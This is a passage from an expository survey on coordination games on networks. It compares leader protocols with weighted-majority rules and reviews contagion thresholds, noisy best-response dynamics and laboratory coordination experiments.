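The original variance-based Shapley distributions are also better than Hutchcroft and colleagues could show. Peretz and Kraizberg prove that for two-valued actions the distance between them is at most a constant times p(1 + log(1/p)). Proposition 1 gives the weaker bound 2√p because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality doesn't account for how the difference X − Y is distributed. For two-valued actions, this difference is zero except on a rare event. The sharper proof bounds how much the pieces of an action can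 contribute on an event that rare.

### Why real numbers are different

The entropy argument fails if agents choose real numbers, such as room temperatures. Two neighbours' temperatures can be very close without being equal, so knowing one may leave many bits of uncertainty about the other.

The loss from using leaders can then be much larger, as the weighted sums of coins on a long ring show. Their weights fall evenly from r + 1 for an agent's own coin to 1 for the farthest. Moving one place along the ring changes the weights of 2r + 2 coins by 1 each, so the difference between two neighbours' sums has variance 2r + 2. Each sum has variance at least r(r + 1)(2r + 1)/3. After scaling to variance 1, the inefficiency is at most

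½ · (2r + 2) / (r(r + 1)(2r + 1)/3) = 3/(r(2r + 1)),

which is below 3/r². At r = 100 the sums achieve 0.00015, against 0.005 for leaders, and the ratio of about 34 keeps growing in proportion to r. If ε is the inefficiency of the sums, leaders have an inefficiency of order √ε, so for real numbers the square root in Theorem 3 is unavoidable.

### A compromise between three coins

With two actions, another protocol can beat community leaders, because under community leaders each agent has to follow only one source. Suppose r = 1 and three announcers each flip a coin. Each announcer is tied to its own outer group of 1,000 agents. A middle group of 1,000 agents is tied to all three announcers and all 3,000 outer agents. There are no other ties, so almost all ties join the middle group to an outer group.

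If each outer group copies its own announcer and the middle group follows the first announcer, the middle group always matches the first outer group and matches each of the other two half the time. On average, a third of the ties are mismatched, which gives an inefficiency of about 0.67. Splitting the middle group among the announcers gives the same result. Following someone other than an announcer doesn't help, because an agent in one of the groups can lead at most one member of its own group.

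If the middle group instead plays the majority of the three coins, it matches each outer group three quarters of the time. The inefficiency is then about 0.50.

No other rule works better for the middle group. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) proves that among all two-valued functions of an odd number of coins, the majority has the largest total correlation with the individual coins. With three coins, this total is 1.5 for the majority and 1 for copying a single coin.

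A similar effect occurs in a problem where nobody communicates. In *Coin flipping from a cosmic source*, a satellite broadcasts random bits, several parties receive copies with random errors, and they all want to produce the same fair bit. According to *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources on large alphabets* (2012), two parties do best by using the first bit, but many parties do better by taking the majority of all the bits.

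Adding more outer groups does not widen the gap between the majority protocol and community leaders in the coordination game. With five announcers and five outer groups, the majority protocol has an inefficiency of 0.625 and community leaders have an inefficiency of 0.8, a slightly smaller ratio than with three. The ratio can be large only if neighbours almost always match even though they cannot all follow the same coin.

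### Rules that differ on one pair of outcomes

Peretz and Kraizberg build such networks from weighted majorities. Each of k coins has a positive weight, and an agent plays +1 if the coins that came up +1 have more total weight than the others. With weights 3, 2 and 2, any two coins outweigh the third, so the rule is the ordinary majority. With weights 5, 2 and 2, the first coin outweighs the other two combined, so the agent always plays the first coin's value.

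As the first weight rises from 3 to 5, the rule changes only at 4, where the first coin exactly balances the other two. The result then flips for two of the eight possible outcomes: the one where the first coin is +1 and the others are −1, and its opposite. With more coins, the rule also normally changes on one outcome and its opposite at a time as the weights gradually change. Two rules are adjacent if they differ on exactly one such pair, so adjacent rules for k coins disagree with probability 2/2^k.

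Three coins have four such rules, the majority and the three that copy a single coin. Five coins already have 81.

The network contains k announcers and, for every rule, a group of N agents who use it. Each of these agents has ties to the announcers of all the coins that can affect its rule. Agents in groups with adjacent rules also have random ties to one another, and these make up nearly all ties if N is large. The announcers broadcast their coins and play them, and every other agent applies its own rule. Neighbours in different groups mismatch with probability 2/2^k, so the inefficiency is close to 4/2^k, which is 0.0039 with ten coins.

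### Why leaders must cut more ties

Now suppose instead that each agent follows a single announcer. In each group, some share of the members follows coin 1, some share coin 2, and so on. If a coin cannot affect a group's rule, no member of that group follows it, because none of them has a tie to its announcer.

Suppose we pick random weights that add up to 1, lower the weight of coin 1 to zero, then gradually raise it back while the other weights stay fixed. At the start of this path, coin 1 has too little weight to affect the result, so nobody in the corresponding group follows it. By the end, the share following coin 1 may be positive. This share can change only where the path crosses from one rule to an adjacent one.

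Doing this for every coin gives k paths that all end at the same rule, and the shares of that group's members who follow the k coins add up to 1. The shares must therefore change by at least 1 in total along the k paths, however one assigns the leaders.

These changes lead to cut ties, which are ties between agents with different leaders. Peretz and Kraizberg set the probability of a tie between members of two adjacent groups equal to the probability that a random path crosses from one group's rule to the other's. This probability is the same whichever coin's weight is rising, because each coin is either +1 or −1 in an outcome and no coin counts for more than another. If the shares following each coin differ between two groups by a total of D, at least a fraction D/2 of the ties between the groups are cut. Together with the path argument, this implies that any assignment cuts at least N²/2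 ties on average over the random ties.

The total number of ties between groups is about N²P, where P is the average number of changes of rule along a single path. Peretz and Kraizberg, who used ChatGPT for this calculation, found that

P = C(2k − 2, k − 1) / 2^k,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The share of ties cut is therefore at least about 1/(2P). For three coins P is 3/4, which gives 2/3, the same value as in the example with three outer groups.

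A single random network has to work against every possible assignment of leaders. The number of assignments grows exponentially in N, but the probability that a given assignment cuts far fewer ties than average falls exponentially in N². With large enough groups, some network therefore comes arbitrarily close to the values in the table.

| Coins, k | Inefficiency with weighted majorities | Inefficiency with leaders, at least | Ratio, at least | Largest ratio the entropy bound permits |
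|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.229 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.0039 | 0.0105 | 2.7 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 0.0000038 | 0.0000148 | 3.9 | 20.4 |
| 100 | 3.2 × 10⁻³⁰ | 2.8 × 10⁻²⁹ | 8.8 | 100.4 |

The ratio is about √(π(k − 1))/2, which grows without limit. Since the inefficiency ε of the majorities is 4/2^k, k equals log₂(4/ε), and leaders do worse by a factor of order √log(1/ε). This factor grows extremely slowly, reaching ten only at about 128 coins, when fewer than one in 10³⁸ ties is mismatched.

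Letting agents follow someone other than an announcer does not help leader protocols. With r = 1, an agent in one of the groups can lead only itself and its neighbours, whose rules are adjacent to its own. By a standard inequality, there is a coin whose flip changes the result of the leader's own rule with probability at least 1/k. When k is at least 5, adjacent rules differ too rarely to cancel this effect, so the same coin also affects the neighbours' rules. All the followers could therefore follow that coin's announcer instead, without cutting any more ties between groups.

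### The majority protocol is an equilibrium

Hutchcroft and colleagues asked about equilibria, so agents must also want to follow their rules. An agent whose rule gives +1 has no reason to play −1 if all the coins it hears came up +1. Otherwise, some coin i that affects its rule came up −1, and we raise the weight of i from zero along the random paths as before.

Some of these paths enter the agent's rule from an adjacent rule, and some leave it for another. Giving more weight to a coin that came up −1 can only turn a +1 into a −1, so any neighbours who play −1 are in groups that paths go to from the agent's rule. No path starts at the agent's rule, since coin i affects it, but some end there, so on average paths enter the rule more often than they leave it. Ties are random, with the same probabilities as the crossings. In a large network, the agent therefore has more ties to the groups that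 paths come from, where everyone plays +1, than to the groups they go to. Most of its neighbours play +1, so it wants to play +1 too.

At most k of its neighbours are announcers who may disagree with it, too few to matter when N is large. Announcers do not gain by deviating either. The two actions are equally good for them, and a coin never pushes a weighted majority in the opposite direction, so they get the most matches by announcing the action they play.

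The protocol is action-symmetric and uses only public messages. Its existence means the answer to the question is no, even if we allow leader protocols a constant factor.

For a message radius r above 1, Peretz and Kraizberg replace each tie between an announcer and a group member with a chain of r ties, and the agents in the chain copy the announcer. With k coins, the comparison still holds if r is below 2^(k−2)/k, so ten coins allow a radius of up to 25 steps.

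These chains can also be used to check whether agents would change the messages they relay. The last agent in a chain could alter the coin before passing it on to a group member, but it has no reason to. The group member's action is more likely than not to match the coin it hears, so the agent has the best chance of matching both of its neighbours if it passes on the true coin and plays it.

### Trees and networks with few neighbours

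On a finite tree, leaders are optimal up to a factor of 4. The proof does not require sources to share the credit for a joint effect equally. It allows any influence distribution that gives every set of sources at least the share of the action's variance that the set explains on its own. These distributions form what game theorists call the core, which contains the Shapley distribution and usually many others.

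If two agents mismatch with probability p, the share of variance that any given set explains differs by at most 4p between their actions. Peretz and Kraizberg use this to show that every distribution in one agent's core is within distance 4p of some distribution in the other agent's core, a bound with no logarithm.

On a tree, one can choose the distributions one agent at a time. Start at any agent, pick a distribution from its core, and work outwards, each time picking the distribution closest to that of the previous agent. Neighbours' distributions are then at most 4p apart, and the clocks give them different leaders with probability at most 8p. Since the average p is half the inefficiency,

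I_leader ≤ 4 · I_bin.

If the best leader protocol on a tree has an inefficiency of 0.06, no other protocol gets below 0.015.

A constant factor is also enough if r is fixed and nobody has more than Δ neighbours. The proof first cuts every tie whose ends mismatch with more than a tiny probability. The ends of each remaining tie almost always match, and so do any two agents joined by a short chain of such ties. Agents 2r + 1 steps apart mismatch half the time, so no connected piece can contain two of them, and each piece is therefore small. Theorem 2 then gives a leader protocol for the piece that cuts less than one tie on average. Some choice of leaders therefore cuts none, so the whole piece can follow one source.

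The constant in this proof is 8Δ^(8r+4), or about 28 billion for three neighbours and r = 2. The entropy bound gives a smaller factor unless the inefficiency is below roughly 1 in 2^(28 billion), so the result is only of theoretical interest. It shows that, at a fixed r, the ratio in the weighted-majority networks can keep growing only if agents have more and more neighbours. The same constant covers agents who choose real numbers. This is consistent with the ring example, where the ratio grows only because r does.

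### Between √log and log

For small ε, the largest factor by which leaders can lose is thus between about 0.9√log₂(1/ε) and about log₂(1/ε) + 2.4. Peretz and Kraizberg suspect the logarithm may be the true answer in a more general setting, where agents' access to sources does not depend on distance. Their examples are quite special, because every agent uses a weighted majority and, in the basic version, hears only its direct neighbours.

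The argument for trees is harder to extend to cycles. One can again choose each agent's distribution close to the previous one, but small differences add up, and the last agent's distribution may be far from the first agent's, although the two are neighbours. To avoid this, one would have to choose all the distributions together so that neighbours' distributions stay close around every cycle. Peretz and Kraizberg show that wherever this is possible with only a constant loss, leaders are optimal up to a constant factor. The entropy proof avoids the difficulty because each agent's credits depend only on its own action and the common order, but this approach introduces the logarithm into the bound.

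No such choice exists in the weighted-majority networks. The path argument applies to any influence distributions that give no weight to irrelevant coins. With ten coins, it implies that at least one pair of adjacent rules has distributions at least 0.0105 apart, although the two rules disagree with probability only 0.00195. The ratio of these two numbers grows in proportion to √k.

This also rules out a method that Hutchcroft and colleagues suggested, which measures what a set of sources explains by the average size of the best prediction instead of its variance, and computes Shapley values from that. They hoped to show that the resulting distributions differ by at most a constant times the probability of a mismatch. But those distributions also give no weight to irrelevant coins, so on the weighted-majority networks they differ by more than any fixed constant times that probability once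 k is large enough.

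## Coordination without messages, by reacting to neighbours

In an older approach to coordination on networks, agents send no messages. From time to time, each agent looks at what its neighbours are doing and switches to the action with the highest payoff against them. Economists call this best-response dynamics. One action is usually better or safer than the other. Unlike researchers who study messages, these economists ask whether the better action takes over, and how fast, when everyone starts with the worse one.

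Suppose two neighbours get 1 each if they match on the old action, 1 + g each if they match on the new one, and nothing if they mismatch. The new action is then a best response for an agent if at least a share

q = 1/(2 + g)

of its neighbours use it. A gain g of 50% makes q equal to 0.4. With no gain, q is ½ and the game is a pure coordination game.

### How far an action can spread

In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) considers an infinite network in which a finite group starts with the new action and everyone else with the old one. The contagion threshold is the largest q at which some finite group can spread the new action to the whole network.

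On a line the threshold is ½. If q is at most ½, an agent adopts once one neighbour has, so two adjacent adopters become four in the next period, then six, and so on. If q is above ½, an agent adopts only when both neighbours have, so a block of adopters never grows.

Morris proves that no network has a threshold above ½. This is because, when q is above ½, each new adopter has more neighbours among the adopters than outside, so its switch reduces the number of ties between adopters and non-adopters. A finite starting group has finitely many such ties, so only finitely many agents can ever join it.

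Many networks have a lower threshold because some groups keep the old action. A group is p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of its neighbours inside, so a stable community is a ½-cohesive group. If a group is more than (1 − q)-cohesive and all its members use the old action, less than a share q of each member's neighbours use the new one, so no member ever switches. On a square grid, two adjacent rows form such a group when q is above ¼, because each agent has three of its four neighbours inside. A finite starting group leaves infinitely many pairs of rows untouched, so the new action cannot spread to the whole grid when q is above ¼, which is the grid's threshold.

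Clustering doesn't change the threshold here. The working-paper version, *Contagion* (Morris, 1997), gives an example of families of four who all know one another, with one outside tie per person. Clustering is about 0.5, compared with 0 on the grid, but each family is also ¾-cohesive, and the threshold is again ¼ if the network is connected.

The threshold is close to ½ if neighbourhoods grow slowly and the network is sufficiently uniform. Suppose that every agent far from the starting group has the same share b of its ties leading back towards the group, and ignore ties between agents at the same distance, who form a layer. If b is below ½, the number of ties from one layer to the next grows exponentially, by a factor of (1 − b)/b per step. Slow growth therefore requires b to be about ½, and the new action can then advance layer by layer whenever q is below b.

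The threshold can be lower if either condition fails. A tree where everyone has three neighbours grows quickly, and only one of an agent's three ties leads back towards the starting agent, so the threshold is 1/3. The grid grows slowly but is not uniform. Of the 4k agents at distance k from a given agent, all but four have two neighbours closer in. The four at the tips have only one, so the threshold is 1/4. It rises to 3/8 if agents also interact with their diagonal neighbours, and approaches 1/2 as the range of interaction increases.

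Slow growth is not necessary, however. Morris describes agents on a line who interact with everyone within n places and also have up to m ties in a tree-like hierarchy. The hierarchy makes neighbourhoods grow exponentially, but the threshold is still at least n/(2n + m), which is 0.48 when n = 50 and m = 5.

### Random errors

When q is between ¼ and ½, adoption on a grid cannot spread beyond the smallest rectangle around the adopters. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, point out that a small amount of noise changes this. If one agent next to a side of the rectangle adopts by mistake, the agents beside it along that side have two adopting neighbours each, and adoption can spread along the whole row.

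Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that the speed of this process depends heavily on who interacts with whom. In large populations where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, history largely determines what people do. When people interact with small sets of neighbours, errors can plausibly cause the safer action to spread through the population.

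In an example ring of 1,000 agents, the gain is 50%, the error rate is 1%, and each agent revises its action once per period on average, at random times. When an agent adopts by mistake, there is a 2/3 chance that one of its two neighbours revises before it does. That neighbour then adopts too, because half its neighbours now use the new action. The two adopters support each other, and their block grows by about one agent per period at each end. At first, about seven such blocks start per period, and half the ring has adopted after about ten periods. A ring of a million agents takes no longer, because it has proportionally more blocks.

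If all 1,000 agents react to the whole population instead, nobody wants to adopt until about 400 others have. Only about ten agents err at a time, and the chance that 400 err together is below one in 10^500.

Young (2010), in *The Dynamics of Social Innovation*, identifies the groups that give a new action a foothold. A group is autonomous if its members settle on the new action even while everyone outside keeps to the old one. If the whole group switches, matches on inside ties become more valuable by g, while matches on boundary ties, worth 1, are lost. An autonomous group must therefore satisfy

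(boundary ties) / (inside ties) < g.

With a gain of 50%, six adjacent agents on a ring are enough, since they have two boundary ties and five inside ties. On a grid, a six-by-six square of agents is enough, with 24 boundary ties and 60 inside ties. Smaller gains require larger groups. If every agent belongs to an autonomous group of limited size, the time until nearly everyone has adopted stays bounded however large the network is.

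In Young's simulations with a gain of 100%, the new action reaches 99% of agents in under 25 periods, both on a grid and on a ring where everyone has four neighbours. A single agent whose neighbours all keep the old action would take more than 50 periods on average to try the new one. Once a few agents have adopted it, their neighbours follow much faster than they would on their own.

Young also compares two networks in which everyone except a central hub has four neighbours. One is a tree, while the other has a similar shape but consists of groups of four who all know one another. With a gain of two thirds, reaching 99% takes under 25 periods in the network of groups, whatever its size, but the time grows without limit in the tree as the network gets larger. Clustering helps here because it creates groups with few outside ties. The grid has no clustering, and Young attributes its speed to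 the small boundaries of large squares.

If agents very rarely make errors, the new action takes extremely long to appear anywhere, but if errors are too common, agents cannot stay coordinated on it.

### The barrier that determines the time

Montanari and Saberi found a quantity that determines how long agents on any network take to adopt the new action when errors are rare. Suppose agents switch to the new action one at a time. The score at each stage is the number of ties between agents who have switched and agents who have not, minus a bonus for each agent who has switched. The bonus is g/(2 + g) times the agent's degree, or a fifth of its degree when the gain g is 50%. The score rises to a peak and eventually falls. The height of the peak depends on the order of switching, and the lowest possible peak, Γ, is called the tilted cutwidth.

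The new action can also stall at a late stage, in a part of the network that is hard to convert. Montanari and Saberi therefore calculate Γ for every part of the network, assuming that everyone outside it has already switched, and take the largest value. The time until everyone has adopted is then roughly

e^(2βΓ),

where β is larger the more reliably agents choose the better action.

With a gain of 50%, the peak on a ring is 1.6. It comes at the first switch, which creates two mismatched ties and earns a bonus of 0.4 (2 − 0.4 = 1.6). On a large grid, the best order builds up a compact block, and the peak is 6.4, reached when seven agents have switched. Neither value depends on the size of the network. If 1,000 agents all interact with one another, the peak is about 160,000, reached when 400 have switched.

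In a large random network where everyone has three neighbours, a small connected group of m adopters has m + 2 boundary ties, as in a tree. Subtracting its bonus of 0.6m leaves 0.4m + 2. This rises with m until there are enough adopters for many ties to close loops among them, so the peak is proportional to the size of the network and the time grows exponentially with that size. The barrier disappears when the gain is above 100%, because one adopting neighbour in three is then enough for an agent to switch.

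More generally, Montanari and Saberi prove that Γ stays bounded on networks that fit into a space of few dimensions with only short ties. On small-world networks, Γ is proportional to the number of agents n if the long-range ties mostly join distant agents and the gain is small. If most of the long-range ties are fairly short and the gain is not too large, Γ still grows at least in proportion to log n / log log n, because small, densely connected regions are slow to switch in the last stages.

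### Limits on the time for any network

These exponential times require rare errors and a moderate gain. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, prove that otherwise the new action spreads quickly on every network. If agents initially err at least 5% of the time and the gain is at least 150%, the new action becomes widely used in fewer than 80 revision periods on average. A revision period is the time in which each agent revises once on average.

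The proof uses the probability f(x) that an agent adopts when a share x of its neighbours have adopted, and the highest convex curve that never rises above f. On any network, the average of f over all agents is at least the curve's value at the average x. If the curve exceeds the current adoption rate by at least μ until half the population has adopted, adoption rises by at least μ per period on average, and reaching one half takes at most 1/μ periods. For an error rate of 5% and a gain of 150%, μ is about 0.0145, which gives an upper bound of 69 periods.

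Kreindler and Young give the example of a new communication technology that is twice as good as the old one. If people reconsider their choice once a week and initially err one time in ten, the new technology becomes widely used in less than seven months on any network.

"Widely used" here means that half the population has adopted, with each agent counted in proportion to its number of neighbours. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019), in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, point out that on a star, where every other agent's only neighbour is the one in the centre, the central agent alone makes up half the total. They prove a bound for ordinary shares of the population, which also covers one-way ties and networks that change over time. This bound is looser, and for the same f it guarantees adoption by half the population in about 420 periods instead of 69. It does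 not apply if the gain or the noise is too small, and on some networks the time then grows without limit as the population gets larger.

More neighbours can also make agents more reliable. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies agents who make fewer errors when more is at stake, and each extra neighbour raises the stakes. In one case with two equally good actions, an agent whose neighbours all agree errs 12% of the time with four neighbours and 0.7% of the time with ten. The long-run probability that the whole population plays the same action therefore rises with the number of links, and for large populations it is highest when everyone has the same number of neighbours. This result describes only the long run, which a well-connected network can take exponentially long to reach.

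### When neither action is better

Reacting to neighbours is less effective in a pure coordination game, where matching on either action gives the same payoff. Morris proves that if neighbourhoods grow slowly, there is always an equilibrium in which some agents play one action for ever and others play the other. This is because the repair procedure for stable communities, which expels unstable members, cannot remove everyone from a group that has fewer boundary ties than members. The members who remain form a stable community, and two such communities can keep playing different actions indefinitely.

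Suppose agents on a long ring each start with a fair coin flip, then revise one at a time and keep their action when their two neighbours differ from each other. Any two adjacent agents who match never change again. Only agents who differ from both neighbours switch, and the switching soon stops, leaving an inefficiency of 1/e, or about 0.37. With leaders, the inefficiency is 0.33 at a message radius of only 1, and 0.05 at a radius of 10.

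Agents do better if they flip a coin whenever their neighbours disagree. On a ring, this amounts to copying a randomly chosen neighbour at each revision. Tracing an agent's current action back to the neighbour it came from, then to that neighbour's source, and so on, gives a random walk through the network. Two neighbours match if their walks have met; otherwise their actions go back to separate coin flips and match half the time. The inefficiency is therefore the probability that the two walks have not met.

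On a ring this probability falls to about 1/√(πt) after t periods, or 0.06 after 100. In a large random network where everyone has three neighbours, the walks are as likely to move far apart as to meet, so the inefficiency stays near 0.5 until they have had time to explore much of the network. Copying can also fail on amenable networks, even though good coordination is possible there. On a three-dimensional cubic lattice, the walks from two neighbours have only a 34% chance of ever meeting, so the inefficiency never falls below 0.66, whereas leaders of large enough cubes could bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

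If agents make errors, *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) gives an upper bound on how long such play can depend on where it started. The bound is exponential in the cutwidth, which is the tilted cutwidth without the bonus. The cutwidth is 2 on a ring of any length but about 100 on a grid of 100 by 100 agents.

### Knowing what others know

Before joining a protest or strike, people may need to know that enough others will take part. *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) studies people who use their ties to tell one another how willing they are to join. Each person joins only if the number of participants reaches their own threshold.

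Suppose four people would each join a protest of at least three, but know only their own threshold and those of their neighbours. If they form a square, each person knows three people, including themselves, who would join a protest of that size. But Anna cannot count on her neighbour Ben, because she does not know the threshold of the person opposite her, and Ben does not know the threshold of Anna's other neighbour. For all Anna knows, Ben has only her to rely on, so she stays at home, and the others do the same for the same reason. If three of the four instead form a triangle and the fourth is tied to one of them, there are still four ties, but the three in the triangle know one another's thresholds, know that the others know them, and so on. This common knowledge allows all three to join.

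In an earlier working paper, *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, Chwe finds that groups whose members all know one another provide the common knowledge that collective action requires. In the 2000 article, Chwe shows that the smallest networks sufficient for everyone to join consist of stages, ordered from initial to late adopters. Through their ties, members of each stage gain common knowledge among themselves, and members of later stages learn about earlier ones.

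These tightly linked groups let members be sure of one another, which they need in collective action before they take a risk. In a community with a leader, members can match by each following one private message, even if they know nothing about one another.

### Where the answers agree with amenability

The table compares four networks, with times that assume a gain of 50% and rare errors. For the random network, it gives the contagion threshold of the infinite tree that the network resembles.

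| Network | Can leaders make inefficiency as small as they like at a fixed r? | Contagion threshold | Time for the better action to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long ring | Yes | 1/2 | Does not grow with the network |
| Large grid | Yes | 1/4 | Does not grow with the network |
| Large random network, three neighbours each | No | 1/3 | Exponential in the number of agents |
| Everyone linked to everyone | Yes, with r = 1 | Not defined | Exponential in the number of agents |

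The results on speed mostly match amenability, because both depend on groups with few outside ties. Such a group loses little by following its own leader, and it can keep a new action while its neighbours keep the old one. The two differ when everyone is linked to everyone. One leader can then coordinate the whole population at once, but agents who only react to one another need hundreds of simultaneous errors to leave the old action.

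The contagion threshold measures something different from amenability. It is higher on the three-neighbour tree, which is not amenable, than on the grid, which is. A few badly placed agents, like those at the tips of a diamond on the grid, can stop contagion but hardly affect the average number of mismatches. The time until everyone adopts is also sensitive to small dense regions, which count towards (ε, r)-amenability only in proportion to their ties.

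In the risky game of Rospuskova and colleagues, coordination depends on how many signals about outside conditions an agent's neighbour sees that the agent does not. On a line there is only one such signal, however far agents can see, and the agent can never be confident about what it showed. On a grid the number grows with r, so the share of favourable signals among them becomes predictable. Large differences between neighbours' surroundings therefore help agents take a risk together, which is almost the reverse of tie-breaking, where small boundaries help.

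## Laboratory experiments on coordination in networks

Several research teams have put people on networks and paid them to match others. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, used the task closest to the pure coordination game. They asked people to name a face, and any name was equally good if the partner typed it too.

### Naming a face

Centola and Baronchelli placed 120 people on rings where each person was tied to the two nearest people on each side, 96 on random networks where each person had four neighbours, and 264 in fully mixed groups where anyone could meet anyone. Most groups had 24 or 48 members. In each round, the software paired each player with a random neighbour and gave both 20 seconds to type a name for the same face. A match earned each player 50 cents, and a mismatch cost each 25 cents. Players then saw the name their partner had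 typed, but nothing about the rest of the group. They did not know how many people were playing or how many neighbours they had.

On some rings of 24 players, half the pairs matched as early as the fourth round. Progress then slowed, and the average match rate was still no higher than 75% after 25 rounds. It was no higher on random networks. In both kinds of network, about a third of the players on average used the most popular name, and never more than 45%. In the fully mixed groups, fewer pairs matched at first, but all 24 players were using the same name after 20 to 22 rounds.

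Local conventions formed on the rings. Nearby players settled on the same name, and mismatches were concentrated at the borders between stretches with different names. The 75% rate fits this pattern. If four names each held a quarter of a ring of 24, 12 of the 48 ties would cross a border, and the other 75% of neighbouring pairs would match. On the random networks, groups of neighbours also kept different names, although few of a player's neighbours were linked to one another. Centola and Baronchelli attribute this to the same people meeting repeatedly.

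A mismatch rate of 25% means an inefficiency of 0.5, but coin flips are the wrong benchmark when there are many names. In one version of the task, players chose from a list of ten names, so random choices would have mismatched 90% of the time, giving an inefficiency of 1.8. The results were the same with this list as with free choice, so agreement probably did not depend on a few obvious names.

Ellison's prediction of faster change on rings does not apply here, because all names paid the same and none was established at the start.

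In *Network structure shapes consensus dynamics through individual decisions*, Priniski, Linford and colleagues (2026) repeated the naming task with 420 people in groups of 20 or 50. Each group played 40 rounds, either on a ring where each person had four neighbours or in a fully connected network. Again a common name spread reliably in the fully connected groups and much more slowly on the rings.

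Another 620 people had to match hashtags about the Fukushima nuclear disaster. They took longer to agree than the people matching names, and the type of network made less difference. The most successful hashtag, #Nuclear, matched about 40% of the time, compared with 65% for the most successful name, Emily. Hashtags such as #Tsunami and #Earthquake refer to different parts of the story, so players were less willing to drop their own for a partner's. Names were closer to the interchangeable options in the theory.

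The payment scheme followed the theory less closely. Players earned a point per match, but only the top scorer won the $10 bonus, so each match also helped a rival.

Priniski and colleagues measured agreement by the share of the group using the most common answer, which can differ greatly from the share of neighbouring pairs that match. If a ring of 50 players splits into two halves that use different names, this measure is only 50%, yet 94 of the 100 ties join players who match.

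### Payment only for unanimity

Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010), in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, paid 36 students two dollars each if all of them chose the same one of nine colours within three minutes, and nothing otherwise. Students could change their choice at any time and saw only their neighbours' current choices. The software shuffled the colours separately for each player, so one player's red could be another's blue. This made a plan such as "everyone choose red" useless, and so enforced much the same symmetry that the theory assumes.

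Judd and colleagues started with a chain of six groups of six students, in which all members of a group were neighbours and a single tie joined each group to the next. They then moved a growing share of the ties to random places. The students reached unanimity in 17 of 18 games, but took longer on the more clustered networks. In those networks, each group quickly agreed on a colour, and the groups then spent most of the time competing over which colour everyone would adopt.

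The chain that made unanimity slow is very good for matching neighbours. It has 95 ties, and only five of them run between groups. If each group followed its own leader, the inefficiency would be 0.05 with a message radius of just 1. The students had no reason to accept this outcome, because nobody was paid if even one tie was mismatched.

*Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (Kearns, Judd and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in which 36 students chose between red and blue. Some earned more if everyone chose red, others if everyone chose blue, and nobody earned anything unless the choice was unanimous. The students saw their neighbours' choices and a bar showing the share of network links that joined players with the same colour. They agreed within the one-minute limit in 55 of 81 games.

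Players agreed most often when a minority of 6 to 14 with the most neighbours preferred one colour and everyone else preferred the other. They did so in 24 of 27 games, always on the minority's colour. When two equal groups had opposed preferences, they agreed in only 31 of 54. Well-connected players thus acted much like unappointed leaders, even though the majority would have earned more from the other colour.

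Brocas and Carrillo (2025), in *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, added a correct answer to the coordination game. They placed 415 high-school students and 265 undergraduates in networks of 10, 15 or 20 players. Each player received a private hint about which of two colours was correct, and 60% of the hints were right. Players chose a colour, saw their neighbours' choices and could revise their own for 60 to 90 seconds. Each player earned 50 cents if everyone had the correct colour at any moment, and nothing otherwise.

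| Players in the network | Undergraduates, successful rounds | High-school students, successful rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 26% |
| 15 | 70% | 21% |
| 20, more neighbours, wrong hints spread out | 45% | – |
| 20, fewer neighbours, wrong hints clustered | 5% | – |

When a round failed, about half the players had the correct colour at the end. Brocas and Carrillo give an example of how such a split can persist among 20 players with three neighbours each. Ten choose red and ten choose blue, and everyone has at least two neighbours with the same colour as their own. Only two of the 30 ties connect players with different colours, so the inefficiency would be just 0.13 in the pure coordination game, but the same outcome counts as a complete failure in the experiment.

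### Messages before a single choice

Choi and Lee (2009), in *Communication, Coordination and Networks*, came closer to the theory, in which players exchange messages and then choose once. Groups of four exchanged two or five rounds of messages about their intended actions, and each player saw only the messages of players they were linked to. They then chose among four actions. Everyone earned something if all four players chose the same action, and each earned more if it was their favourite.

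The networks were a line, a star, a triangle with a fourth player attached (the "kite"), and a complete network. Groups matched significantly less often on the line than on the other three, where matching rates were similar. On every network, groups matched more often with five rounds of messages than with two, but the increase was statistically significant only on the line.

Two rounds of messages carry information two steps, and each of these networks has a player within two steps of everyone else. If everyone followed that player, they would match perfectly, even on the line. But the line has two such players in equivalent positions, so its shape does not determine which of them to follow. The star and the kite each have a single hub, and the most common outcome in these networks was the hub's favourite action. In the complete network, all positions are equivalent, but everyone sees the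 same messages and can follow the majority.

### When one action is better

Corbae and Duffy set out to test Ellison's comparison of local interaction with uniform matching. In *Contagion: An Experimental Study* (2000), one action pays more if everyone chooses it. This action is also the less risky one at first, but not later. Corbae and Duffy (2007), in *Experiments with Network Formation*, report that players nearly always settled on the better-paying action whatever the network. But with four players to a group, the two structures hardly differ, since each player has two neighbours under local interaction and three under uniform matching.

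In the 2007 experiment, one random member of each group had to play the worse action, and players could choose their neighbours after the first game. Groups that started as two separate pairs formed pairs again 77% of the time. Groups that started with local or uniform interaction rebuilt their original network less than 3% of the time and switched to pairs 25–30% of the time. Pairs limit the damage because only one player is linked to the one who has to play the worse action. People can reduce mismatches by cutting ties, which is impossible in models with fixed networks.

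The number of neighbours can also affect behaviour directly. Zhang and Bolton (2012), in *Social Network Effects on Coordination*, studied 160 people who played in groups of eight for 20 rounds without messages. Taking part cost 100 or 130 points and earned 80 for each neighbour who also took part. Players had two or three neighbours, drawn afresh each round, and knew only how many they had and how common each number was. When half the players had three neighbours, more than 90% took part in every round. When only a quarter had three, roughly 50–70% took part. This gap appeared even though the average number of neighbours differed only slightly (2.5 and 2.25), so a fair comparison of network shapes has to give everyone the same number of neighbours.

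### How far information could travel

These experiments show how people react to their neighbours, and how much those reactions depend on what they are paid for. They do not test how a message radius limits coordination, because information usually had time to cross the whole network.

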